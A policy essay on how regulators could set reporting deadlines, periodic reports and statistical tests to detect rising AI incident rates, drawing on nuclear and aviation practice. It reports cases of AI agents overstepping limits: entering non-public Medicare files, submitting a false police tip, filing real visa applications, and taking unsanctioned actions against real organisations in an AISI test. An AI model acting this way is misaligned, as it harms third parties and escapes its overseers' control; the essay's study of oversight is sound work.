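In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to use published statistics, but instead it gained access to non-public files in a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

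Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. The access took place early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California). After the breach of Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began reviewing billions of earlier runs, and by 12 August its security team had recorded the Medicare event. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff there first saw the message about 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials did not hear of the event until nine days after the email.

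The discovery interval was therefore about 54 days, the reporting interval 29 days, and the review interval five days for the agency and longer for the government as a whole. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI for taking until 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) adds that he wanted investigators to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have responded better.

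The other case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. On 18 July it was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form there falsely claiming it might have information about a killing. The website's operators marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only from Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

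Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. The police called the delay in "detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to detect the submission and another nine to report it.

Requiring both companies to give notice within 72 hours of discovery would have helped Australia much more than Philadelphia. Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the event instead of 83. The Philadelphia police would have heard after 75 days instead of 81.

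A regulator cannot set a deadline for noticing an incident, but it can require companies to review past agent activity at regular intervals. OpenAI found the Medicare event in a look-back review that it began because of a different incident. Regular reviews would not depend on another incident to prompt them. Every report should also give the dates of the event and its discovery, so that the regulator can see whether a company is taking longer to notice its own failures.

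The average discovery interval can mislead, however, because it rises when a company starts to search harder and a thorough special review turns up old events. Analysts should separate events found by such a review from those found by routine monitoring.

The review interval also needs rules. A developer could meet a deadline with an email that nobody reads, so the law should name a recipient with staff on duty, and the recipient should acknowledge each notice. On 9 October 2026, officials in the Trump administration said they now required AI companies to notify affected parties of security incidents. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* gives no deadline in days. Such notices help victims limit the damage, but a police department that receives one cannot compare it with the company's other incidents, so a copy has to go to the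 regulator for that comparison.

### Deadlines in AI, nuclear and aviation rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets that state's reporting deadlines. Illinois allows less time, and Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* mentions a shorter limit for some incidents. Reports in Illinois must go to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). The Illinois law and New York's RAISE Act both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

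| Rule | Deadlines for event reports |
|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours, including when the developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours; 24 hours for the most urgent incidents |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm; updates at least every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
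| US nuclear rules (10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73) | 1, 4 or 8 hours by telephone, depending on the event; written report within 60 days of discovery |
| EU aviation (Regulation 376/2014) | 72 hours for the initial report; preliminary analysis within 30 days; final analysis normally within 3 months |

The EU AI Act only requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code of Practice sets the specific deadlines. In aviation, an employee has 72 hours to report an occurrence to the employer, which then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. The later steps apply when the employer finds an actual or potential safety risk.

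OpenAI's 29 days in the Medicare case would have exceeded every deadline in the table for a first AI report. Anthropic's nine days would have met California's deadline but not New York's or Illinois's. This comparison covers only speed, because the state laws' definitions would probably exclude both events.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many days it allows. In California, it starts when the developer discovers a "critical safety incident". The developer may have to investigate before it can tell whether an event meets that definition, so a short deadline gives it a reason to delay reaching a conclusion.

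Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only definite incidents. Legislators obtained a 72-hour deadline and extended the duty to incidents that a developer reasonably believes have occurred. Under the EU Code, the reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, and the developer need only suspect with reasonable likelihood that the model caused the harm. Both rules give developers less room to delay a report until they are certain. "Reasonable belief" still depends on the company's judgement, but a regulator can later check that judgement against what staff knew and when.

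An American nuclear plant must report an event discovered up to three years after it happened. AI developers need an equally clear rule that late discovery does not cancel the duty to report, because their look-back reviews can cover months of activity.

### Early notice and later analysis

Within a few hours of an incident, a developer can usually say what happened, whether it has stopped and who else might be in danger. It may need weeks to find out why its controls failed, and longer to establish whether the same weakness contributed to earlier events. If one report has to serve as both the early notice and the later analysis, developers will guess at causes when the deadline is short, and a long deadline will delay the warning.

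The American nuclear rules separate the first notice from the full analysis. A plant telephones the NRC within hours, then files a written report within 60 days covering the cause, the safety consequences and the corrective actions. If later analysis shows that an event was not reportable, the plant can withdraw its telephone notice, so an operator who is unsure loses little by calling. The EU Code similarly lets a developer leave the root-cause analysis out of its first report and supply it later.

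The Code's 60-day deadline for a final report starts when the incident is resolved, so a developer that leaves an incident unresolved can keep sending updates and never owe a final report. The nuclear deadline avoids this problem because it runs from discovery. A regulator could combine the two by requiring an analysis within 60 days of discovery and a short supplement when the fix is complete.

California requires only one brief report to the Office of Emergency Services, due within fifteen days. Amending it is optional, so a developer can comply fully without ever telling the state what caused the incident. Fifteen days is slow for an early warning, and the report contains too little for an analysis. In an emergency, the developer must also give notice within 24 hours, but that notice may go to the police or another public safety agency, so the Office might hear of the emergency two weeks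 after the local police. The Office must review the reports it receives, but has no deadline for doing so.

New York's shorter limit is better for raising an alarm, but it makes almost no difference to detecting slow decline, because an extra 12 days matters little to a regulator looking for a change over several years. The regulator does need to know what caused the incidents, so a second report that explains the causes is more useful than a faster first report.

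Developers may object that two reports double their work and that lawyers will use a hasty notice against them. The first notice can be a few lines long, and only severe incidents would need one, since minor breaches and near misses can wait for the periodic report. The law can also let a company correct honest mistakes in the notice without penalty. SB 53 already takes this approach in its ban on misleading public statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

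### What a periodic report should contain

A periodic report should contain at least the following:

- the number of incidents in each category on the regulator's list, with a written zero where there were none
- near misses, counted separately and with the same few standard fields each time
- exposure, such as hours of agent operation, divided into training, evaluation, internal use and public use
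- the causes of the period's events, and any causes established since the last report for older ones
- every fix the developer has promised, its due date and whether it is overdue
- corrections to the counts in earlier reports

Reporting zero incidents in writing takes little time and creates a record. If an incident from that period comes to light later, the regulator can ask how the company searched before it reported none. A senior executive should sign the report so that a specific person is accountable for it. The report should also include exposure, meaning how much the agents worked, because without it the regulator can't tell whether ten incidents in one quarter are better or worse than five in the quarter before.

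The list of overdue fixes addresses a failure at Davis-Besse, where the NRC never checked that the plant had finished the corrosion programme it promised. If the plant had been required to list unfinished promises every three months, inspectors would have kept seeing the item until somebody closed it. A growing list is also worth watching, since a company under pressure can often describe a good fix within the deadline and then postpone the work to free the same engineers for the next release.

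Corrections are necessary because a developer may discover an incident after reporting on the quarter in which it happened. Suppose OpenAI had filed a report on 30 July 2026 covering April to June. It would have stated in good faith that no agent had entered an Australian government portal, because nobody at the company had yet noticed. In its next report, OpenAI would have had to add the event to the June figures. If it instead counted the event in the quarter of discovery, its figures would be too low for June and too high for August.

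Public disclosures from autumn 2026 show the same distortion. OpenAI disclosed six reports of concerning behaviour in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, and Anthropic released a batch of previously undisclosed cases on 9 October. A plot of the known cases by announcement date would show a sharp deterioration in those weeks, even though the Medicare event dates from June and the Philadelphia tip from July. Part of the apparent surge comes from companies searching their records after Hugging Face. A regulator that has both dates for every event can plot the events by date of occurrence instead.

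### What existing AI laws collect at intervals

SB 53's quarterly summaries cover risk from internal use and don't have to include a count of incidents. A developer could breach its own security limits 30 times in a quarter and truthfully report that the risk of a catastrophe remained low.

The developer may replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The duty also covers only assessments that exist, so the statute does not clearly require a developer to confirm that it made none. Illinois requires regular summaries of the same kind.

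The closest thing California has to a periodic count is a yearly report that the Office of Emergency Services must compile itself. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first one as due on 1 January 2027. Each report will cover the critical safety incidents that the Office has reviewed since the previous one, but the information will be anonymised and combined, so outsiders won't be able to follow one company from year to year. California's threshold is also so high that the total could be zero for years, without any developer having to confirm that it had no incidents to report.

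The yearly figure could also fall because developers start reporting to the federal government instead of California. The Office may designate a federal rule as an acceptable substitute for the state's reporting duty, and that rule need not require any report to California. New York has a similar provision, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. If several developers switched in the same year, California would receive fewer reports even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The state would need copies of the federal reports to keep its yearly figures comparable.

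Under the EU Code, developers update the risk documentation for their most capable models at least every six months. These updates are also risk assessments. Neither the Code nor any of the AI laws in the table of deadlines requires developers to regularly report an incident count together with a measure of exposure.

Legislators could require a regular report with few new administrative arrangements. California already has a confidential channel, a default interval of three months and an office that receives the documents. An amendment would need to set the same interval for every company and add a standard form for counts, exposure and overdue fixes.

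### Monthly, quarterly and yearly cycles

When events appear only in a periodic report and are spread evenly over the period, the regulator learns of them after an average delay of half the period plus the time allowed for filing. The longest delay is the whole period plus the filing time. A quarterly report due 30 days after the quarter ends therefore arrives about two and a half months after the average event. With 30 days for filing, the three common cycles compare as follows.

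| Cycle | Reports a year | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 12 | 1.5 months | 2 months |
| Quarterly | 4 | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| Yearly | 1 | 7 months | 13 months |

These figures assume that the developer notices each event at once. The Medicare event would have taken longer to report because OpenAI did not record it until August. A quarterly report would have disclosed it on 30 October, 133 days after it happened and 50 days after the email that Albanese criticised. Periodic reports therefore cannot replace event reports when somebody outside the company needs a warning.

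With the same filing time, monthly reports would arrive one month sooner on average than quarterly reports, but there would be three times as many. The regulator could gain most of that month while keeping quarterly reports by shortening the filing time. A quarterly report due ten days after the period ends would arrive on average about 55 days after an event, compared with 45 days for a monthly report due after 30 days. Staff would have less time to classify events and establish causes, although they could add the causes to the following report.

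Monthly reports have other drawbacks. Many would contain few or no events, so each would be a poor basis for judging a change. The people who fill them in are often the ones who investigate incidents, so frequent reporting would leave them less time for investigations. People who give the same answers every few weeks can also stop thinking about them, much as cleaning the air coolers became routine at Davis-Besse.

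A yearly report can explain causes in full and costs little, but it is too slow. An event in January would not reach the regulator until the following January, and a company could change leadership twice before anyone outside it compared one year with the next. Yearly reports suit questions that can wait, such as whether last year's fixes worked.

AI companies may say that a quarter is already too long a reporting period because they replace their products so quickly. Within eight weeks in 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 (29 September), Claude Haiku 4.5 (15 October) and Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November). A quarterly total could mix incidents from all three, and the company might have moved its most demanding work to a fourth model by the time a regulator read it.

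This objection is serious for judging individual models but much weaker for tracking safety culture, because the managers, procedures and commercial pressures usually outlast any one model. The corrosion at Davis-Besse developed over at least four years, or 16 quarters. Models also stay in use after their successors appear. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was nine months old when it sent the false tip. If the developer's quarterly report gives the model and date for each event, an analyst can regroup the events by month or by release without extra reports.

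Releases could still trigger a supplement. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The regulator could also ask for a confidential annex listing the incidents and near misses from that model's training and testing, and any fixes unfinished on the day of release. The developer would file the annex when the pressure to ship is likely to be greatest. But the annex could not replace the quarterly report, because some models, including the one in the Medicare case, never reach the public.

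## Measuring incident rates and detecting gradual change

A regulator who wants to know whether a developer has become more careless needs its incident rate. In a fast-growing industry, raw counts will tend to rise even at companies that take as much care as before. Suppose a developer reports 10 incidents in one year and 15 in the next, while the hours its agents work grow from one million to three million. Its incident rate has halved, from 10 to 5 per million hours. The total still matters to the public, because 15 incidents can hurt more people than 10.

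### Dividing by exposure

The NRC tracks the rate of unplanned scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) as a performance indicator for each nuclear plant. It multiplies the number of unplanned scrams in the last four quarters by 7,000, then divides by the number of hours the reactor was critical (sustaining a chain reaction). A plant that runs about 80 per cent of the time has about 7,000 critical hours a year, so the indicator is roughly the number of scrams in a normal year. Two scrams in 3,500 critical hours give a value of 4, and two in 8,000 hours give 1.75. The NRC does not calculate the indicator below 2,400 critical hours, because one scram would make a mostly idle plant look dangerous.

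*Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) explains that accidents in nuclear power are too rare to track, so the industry relies on less serious events that happen more often. Scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns, are one example, and most harm nobody. The paper also cites earlier reviews across many industries, which found that safety culture surveys accounted for only 5 to 15 per cent of the variation in accident and injury rates. A rising incident rate is therefore a reason to examine a company's safety culture, but many other things could have caused it.

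Aviation measures event rates per flight hour, which suits hazards that last for the whole flight, and per flight, which suits the hazards of take-off and landing, when most accidents happen. The choice can change how two airlines compare. If one airline has ten events in 100,000 one-hour flights and another has ten in 10,000 ten-hour flights, their rates per hour are equal, but the second airline's rate per flight is ten times as high.

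### Exposure at an AI developer

No AI regulator has settled on a standard measure of exposure. There are at least four candidates.

| Exposure | Incidents it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | unauthorised actions during long tasks | a faster model does more in an hour |
| Tool calls (each time an agent uses a program, file or website) | actions that reach outside systems | a call may read a file or make a payment |
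| Training runs | skipped checks and monitoring failures in training | runs are few and differ enormously in size |
| Staff | waivers, access breaches and other human lapses | agents take over work from people |

All four change their meaning as the technology changes. An hour of reactor operation in 2005 was much like an hour in 1995, but an agent released this year may do several times as much in an hour as last year's. Counting tool calls partly corrects for this but introduces a different error. If a new model finishes the same task with half as many calls and goes wrong in the same share of tasks, its incident rate per call doubles.

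Agent-hours are probably the best main denominator, since companies can record them for every kind of work and they resemble the hours that nuclear regulators already use. The regulator would have to define them, for instance by adding up the hours of agents that run in parallel and leaving out idle time. Developers should also report the number of tool calls to outside systems. If incidents per agent-hour and incidents per call both rise, the increase doesn't depend on the choice of denominator. Training runs and staff numbers can be used as denominators for the few categories in the table that they suit.

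A developer could lower its reported incident rate by running thousands of agents on harmless chores. Reporting separate rates for training, evaluation, internal use and public use would limit this, because the chores would lower only one of them.

An incident rate can vary widely with the choice of denominator, as Anthropic's search of its own records shows. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports three incidents in more than 141,000 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes a wider search, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. With the four incidents known by then, the rate was one in 120 million transcripts scanned, or one in 2.3 million flagged. The number flagged depends on how the company set its filter, so the last figure isn't an incident rate. The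 481 million transcripts are also a poor measure of exposure if many of them record work in which the model couldn't reach an outside system. The 141,000 runs are the closest to a measure of exposure, because Anthropic chose runs that it believed involved internet access.

### What counts as one incident

The numerator needs a definition too. In the US visa case, a model filed 20 applications on a live government website, one in May and 19 in August according to TVN24's Polish news report *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*. An analyst could count 20 incidents (one per form), two (one per month) or one (a single failure, in which the model used the real form because the practice copy did not load). Even the single failure is partly an inference. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) notes that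 Anthropic's example of the practice form did not name the agency, and that the State Department supplied the visa numbers separately.

The July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents poses the same problem on a larger scale, because about 700 agents took part. If the regulator counted agents, that one event would outweigh everything else the company reported for years and hide any later change in its ordinary incidents.

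The most useful unit to count for detecting decline is the failure of a control. A workable rule would be to count all unauthorised actions that follow from the same failure as one incident, and to count a new incident if the actions recur after the developer has discovered them or after a gap of 30 days. Under this rule, the breach of Hugging Face would be one incident and the visa applications would be two. The later visa incident is worth recording separately because it suggests that the same weakness remained months after the earlier one.

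Developers should report the number of actions, agents and outside parties as separate fields for each incident. A large number of actions may mean nobody was watching. If a developer can't yet tell whether two events had the same cause, it can count them separately and merge them in a later correction.

### A test with a known denominator

Most published AI incidents come without an exposure figure, such as the number of test runs. The July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is an exception. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

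Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, but with so few runs, the underlying rate could be quite different. The 95 per cent confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with the result, is 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. AISI's detection was unusually good. After security staff noticed suspicious data transfers on 28 July, it went back over all the runs with automated scans and expert reading, so it probably missed little.

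The 19 actions are less suitable for calculating a rate because, according to AISI, they were not separate incidents and most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. The 10 runs are not fully independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

The pooled rate also hides large differences between models. Nine of the 10 runs came from the 43 in which AISI used Anthropic's Mythos 5, a rate of 21 per cent. One came from the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none came from the 44 with the other five models. The pooled rate of 8.2 per cent therefore depends on how often AISI happened to use each model.

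The figure also does not describe ordinary products, because the agents had internet access and ran without some of the usual safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. But if AISI repeated the test under the same conditions every year, a regulator could compare the results to look for a trend.

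### What a reported rate consists of

Few developers will search their records as thoroughly as AISI did, so a regulator has to allow for incidents that never reach it. The expected number of reports is a product of four factors:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × probability of detection × probability of reporting

Reporting completeness is the share of incidents that staff notice multiplied by the share of noticed incidents that they report. If agents work one million hours at a rate of 20 incidents per million, and staff notice half of the incidents and report 80 per cent of those, the regulator receives eight reports. If a year later the incident rate has doubled to 40 and staff still notice half but report only 40 per cent of those, the regulator still receives eight. A rising incident rate combined with falling reporting is the most dangerous combination for detecting decline,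 because a weakening safety culture can plausibly cause both.

The number of reported incidents can also rise while behaviour stays the same. Anthropic's first scan missed a batch of transcripts, which the company found in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organisation investigating the incidents. According to SecurityWeek, a scan of that batch found a fourth incident, dating from January, so searching more transcripts raised the count by a third.

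One company's disclosure can make another company more likely to detect its own incidents. A letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, notes that the earliest of the first three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a statement quoted by PJ Media, Anthropic says it first looked for incidents as severe as those it had already disclosed, then broadened the search to milder ones. The broader search alone would raise its count of mild incidents.

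The opposite case is a large exposure with almost no detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that roughly 50,000 contractors had access to models without the usual blocks on dangerous biological requests, over about 133 million exchanges. The setting that removed the blocks also stopped the system from recording flagged messages. Until Anthropic went back through the messages, a report of zero incidents would have been no evidence of safety.

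The regulator cannot separate the incident rate from the two probabilities using only counts and exposure; it also needs audits or independent searches. The calculations below assume that completeness stays constant.

### How much a count varies by chance

Even if nothing at a company changes, it will have more incidents in some quarters than in others. The standard model for this variation is the Poisson distribution, which applies when events occur independently of one another and at a constant average rate. If the regulator expects λ events in a quarter, the probability of exactly n events is

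P(n) = e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!

The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the expected count, is the square root of that count, λ. For 4 expected events it is 2, or half the expected count, while for 40 it is about 6, or less than a sixth.

If a developer is expected to have 4 incidents a quarter and the regulator raises an alarm at 9 or more, chance alone will trigger the alarm in about 2 per cent of quarters, or once in 12 years on average. But if the developer's true incident rate doubles, the count will still stay below 9 in about 59 per cent of quarters.

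When 40 events are expected in a quarter, an alarm set at 54 goes off falsely about equally often and detects a doubling of the rate almost every time. This is the main statistical argument for making near misses and minor breaches reportable. However, a 25 per cent rise, from 40 to 50, sets off the alarm in only about 30 per cent of quarters.

False alarms also become more likely as a regulator tracks more series. A regulator that tracks six categories at each of five developers has 30 series of counts. If each series has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm per quarter, at least one will give a false alarm in about half of all quarters.

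Research on nuclear plants ran into the problem of small numbers at individual plants. *Predictive Validity of Leading Indicators* (Ayres, Wreathall and Merritt, 2001) tested whether measures such as maintenance backlogs could predict later performance at two plants, but limitations in the data restricted the statistical analysis to one. The paper also noted that plants in general had become so good at managing their performance that "very little happens", which leaves little to analyse. The results for normal operation were contradictory. The clearest difference was that backlogs of repairs and temporary modifications were significantly larger in the months before a shutdown that went badly than in the months before another shutdown. Two shutdowns are weak evidence, but a backlog can be measured every month, even when no incident occurs, so the list of overdue fixes in a periodic report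 is useful at companies with few events.

Adding quarters together also makes it easier to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose a developer reports 16 events in one year and 32 in the next. If neither the rate nor the exposure had changed, each of the 48 events would have been equally likely to fall in either year, and chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about 3 per cent of the time (p ≈ 0.03). A rise from 4 to 8 between two quarters is also a doubling, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39 per cent of the time. If the agents worked twice as many hours in the second year, however, the regulator should expect about 32 events even with no change in the rate.

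### Cumulative sum charts

A comparison of whole years is slow, and a fixed quarterly limit ignores every earlier quarter. Seven events, then eight, then seven again would never trigger an alarm at 9, although three such quarters in a row are very unlikely when the regulator expects 4. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses over time. The British statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Its formula is

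Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Xₜ − k)

Here Xₜ is the number of events in quarter t, Sₜ is the running sum and k is an allowance. An analyst uses it as follows:

1. Choose k between the normal count and the count that should cause concern. For a normal count of 4 and a worrying count of 6, the ideal allowance is (6 − 4) / ln(6/4), or 4.93, so 5 is close enough.
2. Start the sum at zero. After each quarter, add the number of events and subtract k.
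3. If the result is negative, replace it with zero. Otherwise a company could build up credit in good years and use it to offset a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum reaches a limit h, which is 6 in this example.

The following counts are invented. None reaches 9, so a fixed limit would produce no alarm, but the CUSUM produces one in the sixth quarter.

| Quarter | Events | Calculation | Running sum |
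|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 + 5 − 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 5, replaced with zero | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 + 7 − 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 + 6 − 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 + 8 − 5 | 7 (alarm) |

One convenient example is weak evidence, so the next table gives the average number of quarters until each method raises an alarm, assuming that events follow the Poisson distribution and the rate stays at the level shown.

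| True rate per quarter | Alarm at 9 or more | CUSUM with k = 5 and h = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (normal) | 47 | 67 |
| 5 | 15 | 14 |
| 6 | 6.5 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM gives fewer false alarms than the fixed limit and detects smaller rises slightly sooner, though the fixed limit is marginally faster for a sudden doubling. The gains are modest because four events a quarter provide little information, and even the CUSUM takes almost a year and a half on average to detect a 50 per cent rise. The CUSUM does better when there are more events and the change is small. With 40 expected events and a 10 per cent rise, a CUSUM with a similar rate of false alarms takes roughly 8 quarters, against about 12 for a fixed limit of 54. The CUSUM is better for detecting slow drift, and a regulator can run both methods in a spreadsheet.

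The allowance has to change in proportion to exposure. If agents work twice as many hours in a quarter, the regulator should expect twice as many events and subtract 10 instead of 5. Otherwise, a company's growth alone would eventually set off the alarm. If the growth is large, the limit h also needs resetting, because chance variation grows with the expected count.

### Why more frequent reports add little

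With monthly reports, the regulator would learn of each event sooner but would have no more events to analyse. Monthly reporting can also make detection worse if the alarm uses a fixed limit. Four expected events a quarter are about 1.3 a month. An alarm set at 5 or more events in a month would go off falsely in about 3.5 per cent of quarters and would detect a doubled rate in about 35 per cent of quarters. The quarterly alarm at 9 gave fewer false alarms and detected the doubling more often, because a single month has too few events to judge the rate.

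A CUSUM avoids this loss because it carries the sum over from month to month. With monthly data, it can raise an alarm partway through a quarter and save a few weeks. But the sum still needs enough incidents to reach its limit, and for small changes that takes far longer than the wait for the next report.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

The Poisson distribution assumes that events are independent, and AI incidents often aren't. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake within hours. In its review of the four break-ins, Anthropic found two recurring tendencies: the model disregarded evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Incidents with a shared source tend to arrive in clusters. If the 40 expected events a quarter come in clusters of five, the regulator should expect only eight independent occurrences,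 and the alarm at 54 will go off falsely in about 18 per cent of quarters instead of 2 per cent. Counting failures of control instead of single actions removes much of the clustering, though probably not all. The regulator should therefore check how much past counts varied before relying on a limit from the Poisson formula.

Changes of model are harder to deal with. Mythos 5 accounted for about 35 per cent of AISI's runs. If AISI had used it in 70 per cent, and the incident rates for Mythos 5 and the other models had stayed the same, the overall rate would have risen from 8 to about 15 per cent even though AISI was just as careful. A developer that moves its internal work to a new model could cause a similar jump. Calculating a separate rate for each model would reveal this, but each rate would be based on fewer events. An organisation's decision to give a riskier model more work may also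 reflect its safety culture, so analysts should not simply adjust the increase away.

Finally, both methods need a normal rate for comparison, and AI developers have had few, if any, normal years. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company also suspended some cybersecurity evaluations. A pause reduces exposure and removes some of the riskiest work, so the incident rate can fall while the pause lasts. In October, Anthropic restricted some types of internet access for models in testing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The restriction may well prevent incidents, but it also makes figures from before and after it hard to compare.

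Even a stable year gives only a rough estimate of the baseline rate. Sixteen incidents in a year suggest a normal rate of 4 a quarter, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2.3 to 6.5. If the true rate was 6 all along, an alarm set at 9 or more incidents in a quarter would go off falsely in about 15 per cent of quarters.

The regulator should keep its original baseline and replace it only for a documented reason, such as a new definition of a reportable event. Recalculating the baseline every year from the latest figures would hide a gradual decline, because each slightly worse year would become the standard for the next. At Davis-Besse, the coolant leakage after the 1999 repair would have looked ordinary compared with the previous year's, but alarming compared with that of 1996. With the baseline fixed, the regulator can then compare developers. If rates rise at every company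 in the same quarter, a wave of searches or a new generation of models is a likely explanation, but if they rise at only one, the regulator should examine that company more closely.

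## Checking whether developers report what happens

If a developer reports more incidents per agent-hour than it did last year, its agents may be causing more trouble, or its staff may have become better at noticing trouble and more willing to report it. If it reports fewer, the company may have improved or people may have stopped reporting. A regulator that treats every rise as bad news will punish the most candid companies, and the others will learn to report less.

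To tell these cases apart, the regulator has to estimate what share of incidents developers report. It can also try to raise that share by making it safer to report incidents and harder to stay silent about them.

### Who reports and who doesn't

Xiamen Airlines, a Chinese carrier, pays bonuses to staff who report hazards and lets them file from their phones. IATA's *Safety Leadership in Practice* lists a surge in reports among the airline's challenges. When an airline encourages reporting in these ways, a rise in reports is weak evidence that flying has become more dangerous.

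In *Analysis of the differences in perceptions of safety reporting systems between collegiate aviation students and airline pilots*, Lyle and Siao (2021) surveyed both groups about the safety issues they had seen and reported. The two groups had witnessed similar numbers of issues, but the airline pilots filed reports more often. The students cited worries about confidentiality as one reason for filing fewer. Someone comparing only the reports would have concluded that the airline had more problems than the flying school. Because the survey relied on people's own accounts, it can't establish how many issues there were.

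Willingness to report also depends on the kind of mistake. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking* examined 2,208 voluntary reports from commercial pilots in Europe and found that the number of reports varied with the type of error. Opportunities to learn were especially lacking where a pilot had made a poor decision. Staff at an AI developer may similarly be less willing to report that a manager waived a check than to report a software fault. Such decisions are the most informative about safety culture, so a regulator with enough events should separately estimate the share of them that gets reported.

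Making reports mandatory does not remove the problem. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) cite evidence of low compliance even when reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work better for risks that reporters and regulators both want to address. Collisions between aircraft and wildlife may be an example. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of those involving commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A regulator should not assume that AI developers will report at anything like that rate, because a developer whose agent has broken into another company has a great deal to fear, whereas a pilot who hits a bird has little reason to fear blame.

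People also stop reporting problems when nothing comes of their reports. Pierobon argues in *Trusting the Process* (2026) that voluntary reporting in aviation depends on people believing that a report will get a meaningful response. Staff at Davis-Besse had lost that belief, according to the plant's own spokesman.

### How aviation protects people who report

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* how he once flew through a corner of controlled airspace in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction, so he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to stay out. Nothing happened, but he reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA runs the system and has no power to punish pilots. According to its *ASRS Database Online*, NASA removes identifying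 details from reports before adding them to the database.

In return, the FAA's rule 14 CFR 91.25 bars the agency from using ASRS reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension for a pilot who filed a report in time and meets its other conditions.

American airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reads each report and agrees on a remedy. In Europe, Regulation 376/2014 protects people who make mandatory or voluntary reports.

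| Scheme | Protection | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| ASRS | no use of the report in enforcement; no fine or suspension for a violation found by other means | accidents, crimes, deliberate violations, lack of competence, reports filed after ten days, another violation in the past five years |
| Aviation Safety Action Programs | corrective action, such as retraining, instead of punishment | crimes, drug or alcohol abuse, falsification, intentional disregard for safety |
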